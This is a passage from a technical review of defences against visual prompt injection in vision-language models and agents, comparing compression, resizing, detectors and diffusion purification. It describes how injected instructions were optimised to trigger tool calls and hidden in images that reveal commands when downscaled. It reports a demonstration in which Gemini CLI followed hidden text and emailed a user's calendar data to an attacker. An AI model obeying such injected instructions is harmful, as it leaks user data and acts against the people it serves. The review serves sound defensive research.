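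Written text worked much better. The researchers took 100 scanned documents, each paired with an ordinary user question, and added one line at the top, an instruction to begin the response with a given string, such as the complete tool call. Another model rewrote the line for up to 50 rounds, with 32 versions per round, until one worked. An attempt counted as a success only if the target model called the right tool with exactly the right arguments.

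The researchers then applied seven defences to the successful images:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Resolution halved and restored | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Prompt: treat the image as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: call tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Extracted text, injections filtered out | 38% | 19% | 46% |
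| Filtered text plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered text between warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Each figure is based on 100 documents, so differences of less than about ten percentage points could be chance. JPEG compression and resizing clearly reduced the attack's success on all three models, but only resizing on GPT-5.5 came near to stopping it. Even these reductions may overstate how well the defences work, because an attack counts as failed if the model misreads a single character in an argument, although the model may still be following the injected line.

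The line of text is bold enough for a person to read, so it should be harder to remove than hidden text. Chen and colleagues also tested fainter versions by changing the colour behind the text, in steps, from black to a shade that nearly matched the page. At the faintest setting, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With letters 8 pixels high, the attack succeeded in 76% of cases on Gemini, but in only 5% on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude.

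Low contrast therefore makes this attack fail on two of the models without any defence, but the attack still works on Gemini, the model that JPEG and resizing protected least. All the defence tests used high-contrast lettering. JPEG might work better against faint lettering on Gemini, because the strokes have smaller coefficients, but Gemini's ability to read faint and tiny text is a reason to doubt it.

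The text-extraction defences use a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to read the document and pass its text to the main model. The main model still receives the image, so it can read the injected line directly. This is probably why filtering the extracted text achieved little on GPT-5.5 and left Gemini at 46%. Adding a warning to ignore instructions found only in the image brought Gemini down to 16%, about the level that the defensive prompts reached without text extraction, so much of the benefit may come from the warnings. A stricter design would replace the image with the extracted text, but the model would then lose every chart, signature and photograph in the document.

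Chen and colleagues state that they did not adapt any attack to these defences. They optimised every line against the undefended model, so the figures apply to a grey-box attacker. The attack uses trial and error on the model's responses, without access to its internals, so an attacker could run the same search with compression switched on.

### The price on clean images

Strong compression can make image classifiers less accurate even without an attack. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) measured classifiers on JPEG images with a PSNR of about 29 dB, far below the 52 dB of the faint logo. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 66.3% for ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and from 80.0% to 70.7% for ViT-B/16, a newer design.

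VLMs and editors may lose more or less than classifiers do. Zhang and colleagues found that a clean image and its compressed copy had an average similarity of only 0.42 in LLaVA's representation, compared with 0.23 for two unrelated images. This is a warning sign, but a shift in the representation does not necessarily change the model's answer.

The quality settings that might remove the faint logo also damage the background. At quality 20, a smooth sky breaks into steps of 5 grey levels, which are easier to see than the logo was. An editor would receive those steps as part of the picture. In documents, halving the resolution blurs the small print, which may well be what the user is asking about. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the users' questions the models still answered correctly under any of the defences, so it is unclear whether the defence that produced the 4% for GPT-5.5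 also made its answers less accurate.

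## When resizing or filtering reveals hidden content

Shrinking an image makes small injected text harder for a model to read, but it can reveal other hidden content. It can make large-scale illusions readable, and some images are built to turn into a second picture when a particular program downscales them. In both cases, a defence that resizes its input can complete the attack.

### How an illusion carries a message

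The usual method combines Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, an add-on network that makes an image generator follow a supplied layout. The maker gives ControlNet a black-and-white picture of the message and gives Stable Diffusion a prompt for an unrelated scene. The resulting image has dark objects, such as coats or doorways, where the message has letters. A weight controls how strictly the scene follows the layout.

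Suppose a letter makes its area 20 brightness levels darker than the surroundings, while the scene's texture varies by 40 levels from pixel to pixel. At full size, the texture obscures the letter. Shrinking the picture from 512 to 64 pixels across averages each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one. If the pixels varied independently, this would cut the texture's variation to 5 levels, while the letter would still be 20 levels darker than its surroundings. The variation in real textures falls less. A strong blur has much the same effect as shrinking, without changing the image's size.

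For *SemVink*, Li and colleagues made HC-Bench, a test set of 112 such images. Half hide words in Latin and other scripts, and half hide objects such as faces, animals and vehicles. The researchers kept the ControlNet weight between 1.2 and 1.4, because people couldn't find the hidden content below that range and the pictures looked unnatural above it.

The 11 VLMs found almost none of this content at full size. Putting the right answer in the question raised the best score only to 10.71%. Telling the models to zoom or adjust the contrast hardly helped either, which is unsurprising because the instruction doesn't change the image. When the researchers shrank the images, scores rose to between 91% and 100%. The abstract gives the figure as over 99%, but the average across models is closer to 98%. Every image in HC-Bench contains a hidden message, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often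 a model would report hidden content in an ordinary thumbnail.

### Illusions that contain commands

Those models date from early 2025 or before. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with illusions that spell out instructions. They generated 5,000 candidates and used an open VLM to select those it could read at 64 pixels but not at 512. They then fine-tuned the generator on the 3,269 that passed and repeated the process.

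An attack counted as a success only if the target model missed the instruction at 512 pixels and reported it in the smaller copy. Across four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. Many image encoders take inputs of 224 or 336 pixels, so ordinary preprocessing would reveal few instructions that the model had missed at 512 pixels. The main danger comes from thumbnails and from defences that shrink images drastically.

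A model can read an instruction without following it. When the researchers put the images on web pages, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden text in about 68% of cases but took an action the attacker wanted in only 4%, against a baseline of 2.33%. If each figure covers all 300 test cases, the 4% is five cases above the baseline, which could easily be chance.

Milder filters don't remove these illusions or prevent a later resize from revealing them. In a separate test, the success rate was 68% without a defence and between 67% and 69% after median filtering, JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur. The blur had a width of 1 pixel, which by the Gaussian formula preserves over 99% of the strength of a pattern that repeats every 50 pixels.

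### Hateful illusions and content moderation

Content moderators, by contrast, want to find the hidden message. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined 62 hateful messages, either words or symbols, with 30 scene descriptions to make 1,860 images. Three annotators found 1,031 messages in the original images and another 540 in blurred or shrunken copies. The remaining 289 images showed no complete message, so the final dataset contains 1,571 illusions.

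The researchers tested six moderation classifiers and nine VLMs on these illusions and on plain pictures of the same messages. The table shows the share that four of them flagged:

| Model | Plain words | Plain symbols | Words in illusions | Symbols in illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (open classifier) | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
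| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

Q16 was the best of the classifiers. Among the VLMs, LLaVA-Next had the best result on illusions, about 10%, with a prompt that described blurring and shrinking the picture step by step. Even among illusions that annotators had spotted immediately, GPT-4o caught only about 5%. No VLM identified more than 9.5% of hidden digits either, so obscure symbols can't explain these failures.

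Qu and colleagues trace the problem to the image encoders. In CLIP's representation, illusions made from the same scene description clustered together, whatever message they contained. CLIP's training captions usually describe the most obvious objects in a picture.

The most effective filter tested was a Gaussian blur followed by histogram equalisation, which spreads the remaining brightness values over the full range. It raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. The order probably matters, since boosting contrast before blurring would amplify the texture too. Li and colleagues found that changing the contrast at full size barely helped. But the filter test included only hateful images, so a classifier that flagged every blurred, high-contrast picture would have scored 100%. These figures therefore don't establish that a moderator could use the filter on ordinary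 uploads.

The researchers' other mitigation was a classifier trained on CLIP features from about 1,500 hateful illusions and as many harmless ones that hid digits or everyday objects. The best version, for which they also retrained CLIP, reached 93.8% accuracy on held-out images. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless illusions. The 80/20 split between training and test images appears random, and the paper doesn't mention keeping messages or scenes separate, so the classifier may do worse on symbols absent from its training data.

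### Images that change when a program shrinks them

An image-scaling attack, unlike an illusion, hides content in the few pixels that a particular downscaling program uses. For example, nearest-neighbour scaling by a factor of 8 keeps one pixel from each block of 64. An attacker can write a second picture into the pixels that are kept. At full size, this second picture looks like faint, scattered specks. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) demonstrated such attacks on commercial image services, including those of Microsoft Azure and Baidu, without knowledge of their exact scaling method.

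The attacker starts with an innocent image $S$ and a target $T$ that the model should receive. They look for the smallest change $\Delta$ that produces the target after scaling:

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out when this is possible. A scaling algorithm computes each output pixel from a window of input pixels. If the window is $w$ pixels wide and the image shrinks by a factor of $\beta$ in each direction, the share of input pixels that affect the result is at most

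$$r = \frac{w^2}{\beta^2}.$$

When an image is shrunk by a factor of 8 in each dimension, nearest-neighbour scaling uses only 1.6% of the original pixels, bilinear scaling with a 2-pixel window uses 6.25%, and bicubic scaling with a 4-pixel window uses 25%. The attacker only has to alter pixels that the scaling uses, so a larger original leaves more untouched pixels around the change to hide it.

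The researchers tested three common libraries. OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed windows for these methods, and at scaling factors above 5, most of the attack images fooled the 36 people in a user study. Pillow widens its bilinear and bicubic windows as the factor grows. Attacks on those two methods had to change so much of the image that participants always noticed the target.

### Safer scaling and its limits

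Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling, which averages every pixel in a block with equal weight. To shift the average of a 64-pixel block by 100 levels, an attacker has to change every pixel by 100, or about 40% of them from black to white. The researchers designed two attacks specifically against area scaling. Both made the classifier classify the result as the target every time, but they largely overwrote the original, with an average PSNR below 9 dB. Choosing an original that resembled the target raised this to at most 16 dB, but the target was still visible.

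Their second defence keeps the existing scaling algorithm but first rebuilds the pixels it will read. A selective median filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours the algorithm will also read. This stopped all the standard attacks and restored the classifier's original prediction in at least 99.6% of cases. On unattacked images, the prediction stayed the same in about 99% of cases. A faster version that picks a random neighbour instead changed up to 11% of predictions on unattacked images. An adaptive attacker could beat the median filter by altering around 40% of the pixels in each window, but altering even 20% left obvious traces.

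These results are strong, but they concern attacks that replace one whole picture with another. Area scaling guarantees only that the small copy matches the local averages of the large one. A large, faint logo or line of text therefore remains in the small copy. An illusion's message becomes easier to read, so the safest filter against an image-scaling attack can also reveal it. In the test by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, area scaling left the success rate at 67%.

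### Attacks on AI products

When TU Braunschweig (2020), the researchers' university, announced their work on scaling, nobody had reported a real attack. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used the technique to deliver written commands to AI products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI agent service.

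The company's tool brightens selected pixels in the dark parts of a photograph. Bicubic downscaling then turns the dark background red, while the unaltered areas stay black and form letters. This is easier than replacing the whole picture, because the attacker needs only enough contrast for the model to read a sentence. To find out which scaling method a product used, the researchers sent it test images with checkerboards, circles and slanted edges and studied the distortions.

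In the most serious demonstration, a user gave an innocent-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Hidden text in the image contained instructions to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The assistant followed them without asking for confirmation, because the researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps, using a default configuration that approved every action automatically. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works.

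Trail of Bits advises services to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a service has to shrink an image, it should show the user the version the model will receive. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image instead, so the user could not see the text that shrinking revealed. A preview only helps if the user looks carefully, and a model may read text too faint for a person to see. Trail of Bits considers it a stronger protection to ask users to confirm sensitive actions, since this also covers commands that arrive some other way.

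Trail of Bits also warns against relying on the least vulnerable scaling algorithm. This is compatible with the advice to use area scaling if area scaling is only one layer of protection. Area scaling blocks a well-understood attack when the defender controls every resize, but many services pass images to a model whose provider resizes them again. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) develops detectors as a further layer and reports strong performance even when the attack changes only a small part of the scaled image, as a line of text would.

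### Checking the pixels the model receives

A purified image may change before it reaches the downstream model. A service might clean an upload at full size and then shrink it to reduce computation, and the model's own software might resize it again. Someone who inspects only the cleaned upload will miss anything that appears later. The selective median filter has a related weakness, because it rebuilds the pixels for one scaling method and one output size. If the service switches to a model with a different input size, the filter may clean the wrong pixels.

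Because resizing can reveal hidden content, a tester has to examine the image after the last resize, as it enters the model. With a closed model, that copy exists only on the provider's servers. If the provider documents a size it accepts without resizing, the tester can send images at that size to reduce the uncertainty about what the model receives.

A moderator can blur and shrink a copy of an image, look for a hidden message and then discard the copy. An editing service should not pass such a copy to the editor, because blurring and shrinking make the message clear and remove much of the detail the user wanted to keep. Li and colleagues propose feeding shrunken images directly to VLMs to improve their vision, but in an agent that follows written instructions, this would make hidden commands easier to read.

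ScaleGuard, a detector by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, uses the revealing filters only for inspection. It has a VLM read the image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. If text appears consistently in the smaller copies but not in the 512-pixel version, ScaleGuard rejects the image. This cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attacked images. After the researchers retrained the attack once to evade the detector, ScaleGuard still cut the attack's success rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 new images.

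ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 matched clean images in the first test, but with a sample that small, the true false-rejection rate could be as high as 4%. It needs ten model calls per image. It also checks only for text, so it would miss a logo or a face hidden in the same way.

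## Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the detail that the noise obscured, whereas compression, resizing and blur only discard information. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, under the name DiffPure, to protect image classifiers from optimised perturbations.

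### The DiffPure procedure

DiffPure applies the forward process to the attacked image $x_a$, up to a noise level $t^*$ between 0 and 1:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

The function $\beta$ sets how fast the noise grows, and $\alpha(t^*)$ is the share of the signal's variance that remains. On a 1,000-step schedule, $t^* = 0.1$ corresponds to 100 steps. A diffusion model then runs the process backwards from $t^*$ to 0:

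$$d\hat x = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\,[\hat x + 2 s_\theta(\hat x,t)]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w$$

Here $dt$ is negative because time runs backwards. The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, which is the direction in which the noisy picture's probability increases fastest. Each step moves the picture a little in that direction, and the last term adds fresh noise, so purifying the same image twice gives slightly different results. Purification doesn't require retraining the downstream model or having examples of the attack.

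Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise grows. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the hidden content, so it covers a logo too, but it doesn't tell a defender how much noise a particular logo requires. They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean image $x$:

$$\|\hat x(0)-x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

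The perturbation is $\epsilon_a$, the two $C$ terms are constants, and $\gamma(t^*)$ is half the integral of $\beta$ up to $t^*$. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, so more noise allows the result to drift further from the original. The perturbation term doesn't shrink as $t^*$ grows, so the bound is lowest at $t^*=0$, where the purifier does nothing. The bound usefully limits the damage but doesn't show that the purifier has removed the hidden content.

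### Too little noise and too much

The noise must be strong enough to destroy the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the picture's details, because the model fills in lost details from what it learned in training. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Raising the noise setting $t^*$ from 0.2 to 0.3 increased DiffPure's accuracy on attacked images from 40.6% to 48.2% but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 74.0% to 72.9%. At 0.4, accuracy fell to 41.7% on attacked images and 61.7% on clean ones.

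Detail invented by the diffusion model can be hard to spot. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show a picture of a dog that a classifier labelled correctly when it was purified with 60 steps of noise, but labelled a frog with 100. They note that the purified pictures may look the same to a person. People using an image editor would mind other invented details more, such as a slightly different face.

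### The faint logo under diffusion noise

Nie and colleagues expected DiffPure to work because optimised perturbations are small, local structures. A large logo is faint but not local, so it needs a separate calculation. Diffusion models usually store brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, where an offset of 2 levels becomes $2 \times 2/255 = 0.0157$. If 80% of the signal variance remains, the signal-to-noise ratio in a single pixel is

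$$\frac{\sqrt{0.8}\times 0.0157}{\sqrt{0.2}} \approx 0.03.$$

Pooling $N$ pixels multiplies this by $\sqrt N$. The ratio is about 4.4 for a logo of 20,000 pixels, the area of a square 141 pixels wide, and about 1.4 for one of 2,000 pixels. With the common schedule in which $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20, this amount of noise corresponds to a $t^*$ of about 0.145, close to the 0.15 that Nie and colleagues used on ImageNet. The same calculation gives these values at other levels:

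| Noise level $t^*$ | Signal variance kept | Pooled ratio, 20,000 pixels | Pooled ratio, 2,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |

These figures are for a picture treated as a single grey channel. With independent noise in red, green and blue, they would be 1.7 times as high. Either way, a noise level that erases a small logo may leave a large one detectable.

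Designers of image generators have observed the same effect. *Simple diffusion* (2023) derives that averaging over $s$ by $s$ pixels raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $s$. Chen (2023), in *On the Importance of Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Models*, found that larger images need noisier schedules because neighbouring pixels repeat much of each other's information. According to *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024), even the maximum noise of SDXL, a widely used image generator, doesn't destroy the coarse content of high-resolution pictures, though that content is much stronger than a two-level logo.

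A noise level chosen for small images is therefore weaker against large shapes in big ones. For example, a logo that covers a tenth of a 768-pixel-square picture has a pooled ratio of about 7.6 with 80% of the variance kept. If the defence first shrinks the picture to 256 pixels across, the logo has a ninth as many pixels and the ratio falls to 2.5.

A denoiser may remove a signal that a detector could find. For a detector given the logo's shape, a ratio of 4.4 typically multiplies the odds that the logo is present by about 19,000, while a ratio of 1.4 less than triples them. But a denoiser isn't given a shape to look for. It may smooth the star away because plain walls in its training images rarely contained faint stars, or it may keep a slightly brighter patch and lose the outline. The outcome has to be tested on a real denoiser.

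Nobody seems to have published this test for a logo at an offset of 2. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It placed optimised low-frequency perturbations on product photos and measured how much of their energy remained after purification. The median was 62% at a noise level of 0.4 across the whole image, and 91% for a purifier that applied lighter noise to most of the image. Coarse patterns can therefore survive, but these could change each colour value by up to 64 levels, 32 times the logo's offset.

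Most of those attacks still failed after purification, so an attack can fail even when its pattern survives. But Nie and colleagues warn that DiffPure can't defend against colour-related corruptions. A patch that is uniformly two levels brighter is more like a colour shift than the fine-grained perturbations DiffPure was built for.

### Choosing where and how much noise to add

Later purifiers try to vary the noise level across pixels and images. Divide-and-Conquer (DC), by Pei and colleagues, adds more noise where the classifier's attention is strongest, on the theory that a perturbation there changes its prediction most. DC turns the activations in each block of the classifier into an attention map, then builds a mask from the regions that exceed a threshold in any map. On ImageNet, it sets the noise level to 0.4 inside the mask and 0.2 outside.

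The denoiser starts at a noise level of 0.4 and first inpaints the masked region. Meanwhile, it repeatedly copies the surroundings from the input image and adds noise to them to match the current step. Once the noise level reaches 0.2, it denoises the whole image together. Pei and colleagues report 74.5% accuracy on clean images and 60.1% under attack. DiffPure, with a uniform noise level of 0.2, had nearly the same accuracy on clean images but only 40.6% under attack.

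Sun, Zhang and colleagues estimate a noise level for each image. Their method, SSNI, uses the length of the score vector, which tends to be greater for pictures that look unlike clean training data. It averages the score over a range of low noise levels, takes the length $n(x)$ of the result, and sets

$$t(x) = \frac{t^* + b}{1+\exp\{-(n(x)-\mu)/\tau\}}.$$

The value $\mu$ is the average length for 5,000 clean images, $\tau$ controls how gradually the noise level changes, and $b$ lets the level exceed the usual $t^*$. An image with an average score gets half the maximum level, and a more suspicious image gets a higher level.

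Most of the benefit is on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, adding SSNI to DiffPure raised clean accuracy from 89.7% to 93.3%. Accuracy under one strong attack rose only from 48.0% to 48.6%, about the size of the variation between runs. On ImageNet, the corresponding gains were 2.0 and 3.3 percentage points. The extra step raised the time per ImageNet picture from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds, although Sun, Zhang and colleagues call it lightweight.

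*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffCAP, a defence for VLMs that adds noise to an image in small steps. After each step, it compares the image encoder's output with the output from the previous step. When the two are similar enough, it stops adding noise and denoises the image. To set the similarity threshold, the researchers add noise to pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarities for both groups follow the same distribution. The defender therefore needs examples of an attack, and the threshold may not suit a different attack.

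Fu and colleagues also prove when noise is enough to restore a classifier's original label. In their theorem, $p_1$ is a lower bound on the probability that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under the same noise, and $p_2$ is an upper bound for any other label. The noise, measured relative to the remaining picture, must have a standard deviation of at least

$$\frac{2\,\|\epsilon_{adv}\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)},$$

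where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a uniform logo, $\|\epsilon_{adv}\|_2$ is $\delta\sqrt N$, the offset times the square root of the number of pixels. The condition is thus a limit on the same pooled signal-to-noise ratio as before. If $p_1$ is 90% and $p_2$ is 10%, the ratio must be below 1.28. The 20,000-pixel logo in the table falls below that only at a noise level between 0.3 and 0.4.

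The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so less noise may well be enough in practice. It also applies to the noisy picture before denoising, and the proof covers a classifier, whereas an editor produces a picture. Neither SSNI nor DiffCAP seems well suited to the faint logo. A two-level shift probably changes the score very little, and the logo only slightly changed the CLIP similarity in the tests by Sun, Hon and colleagues. Both methods would then add roughly as much noise as they add to a clean picture.

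### AgenticPure: purifying the input of an agent

Lin and colleagues tested all three methods as defences placed in front of a VLM agent, using a protocol they call AgenticPure. The agent answers questions or chooses products rather than editing images, so the results can help in choosing a defence for an image editor but aren't enough to decide it.

The main model is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM. In one task it answers questions from TextVQA, a dataset of photographs that contain writing. In the other, it has to choose the product named in the search box of a rendered shop page, which measures 960 by 540 pixels and shows five product cards. The researchers used 250 questions and 200 clean pages for development, and kept a separate set of questions and pages to check the main findings.

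On TextVQA, the perturbation covers the whole photograph and changes each colour value by at most 8 levels. On a shop page, it covers only the photo of one wrong product that the attacker wants the agent to choose, and the change can reach 64 levels. People can see a change that large, although two annotators could still identify the products. The shop results are therefore more about visible interference with a photo than about hidden content.

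For the shop pages, the grey-box attackers made five low-frequency perturbations and three trained to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, which a picture might undergo on a website. On 37 of 60 pages, at least one of these three made an undefended agent choose the attacker's product. A defended agent's correctness score on each page depended on how well it withstood the most damaging perturbation in the whole set.

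Lin and colleagues checked their versions of the purifiers against published results. The published accuracies all fell within their 95% intervals, but for DC and SSNI this check covered only clean images. Their DC reached 69.5% on ImageNet, and the published figure of 74.5% was close to the edge of the interval.

### Small text and the cost of resizing

Diffusion purifiers usually run at the fixed image size of their diffusion model, often 256 by 256 pixels. Lin and colleagues compared this with purifying at native resolution, where the purifier cuts the image into overlapping 256-by-256 tiles, cleans each one and blends the edges. DC-4 is their version of DC with four denoising steps instead of 200.

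Because purification is random, the agent may give different answers to different purified copies of one image. A readout is the rule for turning these answers into a score. The researchers either took a majority vote or averaged the accuracy over several copies, and for the shop task they could also average the model's scores for each product. For each defence and task, they chose the readout that worked best on clean inputs. The table shows the accuracy lost on clean TextVQA images:

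| Purifier | Readout | Clean cost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DC-4, image shrunk to 256 × 256 | vote of 8 | 35.7 |
| DC-4, native resolution | vote of 20 | 4.0 |
| DC-4, native resolution | average of 4 | 10.8 |
| DC with 200 steps, native resolution | average of 4 | 11.4 |
| SSNI, native resolution | vote of 10 | 2.8 |
| DiffCAP, native resolution | vote of 8 | −0.8 |

Shrinking a photograph makes a given noise level more effective against large, faint shapes such as logos, but it also made much of the small writing in these photographs unreadable.

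DC-4's loss of 4.0 points depends on purifying 20 copies of the image and taking a majority vote over the 20 answers. Purification alone takes 1.4 seconds per copy on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. An image editor can't take a majority vote over finished pictures, so the 10.8-point loss for an average copy is probably the better guide to the effect of one purification. The shrunken version would not be close even to that figure.

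DC-4 at native resolution caused a larger loss on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model. Shrinking lowered the score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than DC-4 did at native resolution, so DC-4 itself must have lowered it by about 26.5 points. Lin and colleagues rightly conclude that resizing is harmful on both models, but the 4.0 figure shouldn't be taken as typical of diffusion purification on text.

### Robustness at matched clean cost

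To keep a defence from winning just by degrading the image more, Lin and colleagues matched each purifier with the fixed transformations at the setting that had the highest clean cost without exceeding the purifier's. For DC-4 on the shop pages, this meant JPEG at quality 60, colour reduced to 3 bits per channel, and Gaussian noise of 8 levels. The table gives results against the three hardened perturbations, along with some settings outside the matched comparison:

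| Defence | Clean cost, in points | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| 3 bits per colour | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| Gaussian noise, 8 levels | 2.5 | 33.8% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 85.0% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 31.7% |
| Uniform diffusion, level 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| Uniform diffusion, level 0.2 | 4.0 | 83.3% |
| Uniform diffusion, level 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
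| Uniform diffusion, level 0.4 | 15.5 | 83.3% |

DC-4 kept 85.0% robust accuracy, while no fixed transformation with a similar loss of clean accuracy kept more than 40.0%. The matching is approximate because the losses are uncertain by several points. That imprecision can't explain the gap, though, because JPEG at quality 10 lost more than twice as much clean accuracy as DC-4 and was still less robust. On 273 separate attacked pages, DC-4 kept 83.2% against the full set of perturbations, compared with at most 44.0% for the matched transformations. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the corresponding figures for the hardened perturbations were 78.3% and 28.3%.

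Ordinary website processing narrows the gap. When the researchers shrank the perturbed photos to half size, compressed them at quality 75 and enlarged them again, DC-4 reached 90.8% and the best matched transformation reached 68.3%. On the older model, the remaining gap was 13.3 points. These are all grey-box results, and attackers who know the purifier do better.

The TextVQA attacks, with their limit of 8 levels, are closer to hidden content. On 126 photographs, accuracy was 22.8% without a defence, 87.6% with DC-4, 84.7% with SSNI and 60.6% with DiffCAP. With JPEG at quality 20, accuracy was 66.9% at first, but fell to 57.1% after the researchers added a perturbation trained to survive stronger compression. The comparison with JPEG doesn't account for how much each defence harms clean images, but the result is still good evidence that diffusion purification can remove faint optimised perturbations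 from photographs without making the writing unreadable.

Lin and colleagues also examined why JPEG helps. They predicted the share of frequency coefficients that compression would round back to their clean values, as in the earlier arithmetic on stripes and flat patches. That share correlated weakly with robust accuracy (0.19 on TextVQA and 0.26 on the shop pages). Rounding is evidently part of the reason, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

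### Masks and estimated noise levels

On the shop pages, DC's attention mask had no clear effect. Without it, clean accuracy changed by a quarter of a point and robust accuracy against the full set fell from 87.5% to 84.2%, which could easily be chance. On the separate pages the difference was 1.6 points, which could also be chance. Extending the mask to the whole page lowered clean accuracy by another 8.5 points and did not improve robustness.

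To compare SSNI with a uniform noise level, the researchers chose a level of 0.175, which degraded results on clean pages by the same amount. Against the full set, robust accuracy was 75.0% with the uniform level and 56.7% with SSNI. On the tiles covering the photo, SSNI's estimated noise level averaged 0.078 for clean pages and rose by less than 0.001 when the researchers attacked the photo with a low-frequency perturbation. The score network apparently does not distinguish smooth perturbations from ordinary image content.

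Varying the noise between tiles helped SSNI somewhat. A uniform level of 0.048, the average SSNI chose on attacked pages, kept only 33.3%. SSNI seems to have done better because it gave the photo tiles more noise than the rest of the page, but it would have distributed the noise in much the same way on a clean page. DiffCAP did worse, with robust accuracies between 28% and 35% across five versions of its stopping rule.

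Lin and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the overall noise level, and that the masks and estimated levels add nothing when methods lose the same amount of performance on clean images. This is well supported for visible perturbations on their shop pages, but less certain for faint ones, because SSNI came within three points of DC-4 on TextVQA while losing slightly less performance on clean images. For a defender choosing today, uniform noise at about 0.2 is simpler than DC-4 and nearly as good in these tests.

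### When the attack covers what the user needs

Lin and colleagues traced this result to what they call the decisive element, the part of the input that determines the answer. When they blanked the photo of the requested product, the undefended agent's accuracy fell to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, but it stayed at 93.5% when they blanked a different product.

The attack also depended on perturbing the decisive element, which in TextVQA photographs was the letters. Perturbing only the letters succeeded on 32 of 50 images, while perturbing an equal area elsewhere succeeded on 1 of 21. The attack on the letters had extra optimisation rounds, but without them it still succeeded on half of the images.

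The accuracy lost on clean images also came from that part of the image. On the shop pages, purifying only the product photos lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the entire page, while purifying everything else lowered it by less than one point. The pattern was the same for text in TextVQA. A defence that leaves the rest of the page unchanged therefore avoids almost none of the loss, because the agent needs the pixels that the defence has to change.

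In the hidden-logo attack on editors, by contrast, the logo sits in a plain background, while the user mostly cares about the person in front of it. Purifying only the background could therefore remove the logo with little damage to the rest of the picture, provided that the defence finds the right area and the denoiser doesn't preserve the logo's faint shape.

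## Re-rendering the whole image with another generative model

Re-rendering uses a generative model to produce a new picture with the attacked image as a reference, whereas diffusion purification starts from the attacked pixels and alters them. An autoencoder compresses the image and rebuilds it, an image editor follows an instruction to reproduce it, and a text-to-image model works from a written description of it. Each method relies on a reduced representation of the image, and hidden content reaches the new picture only if that representation preserves it.

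### What fits through the bottleneck

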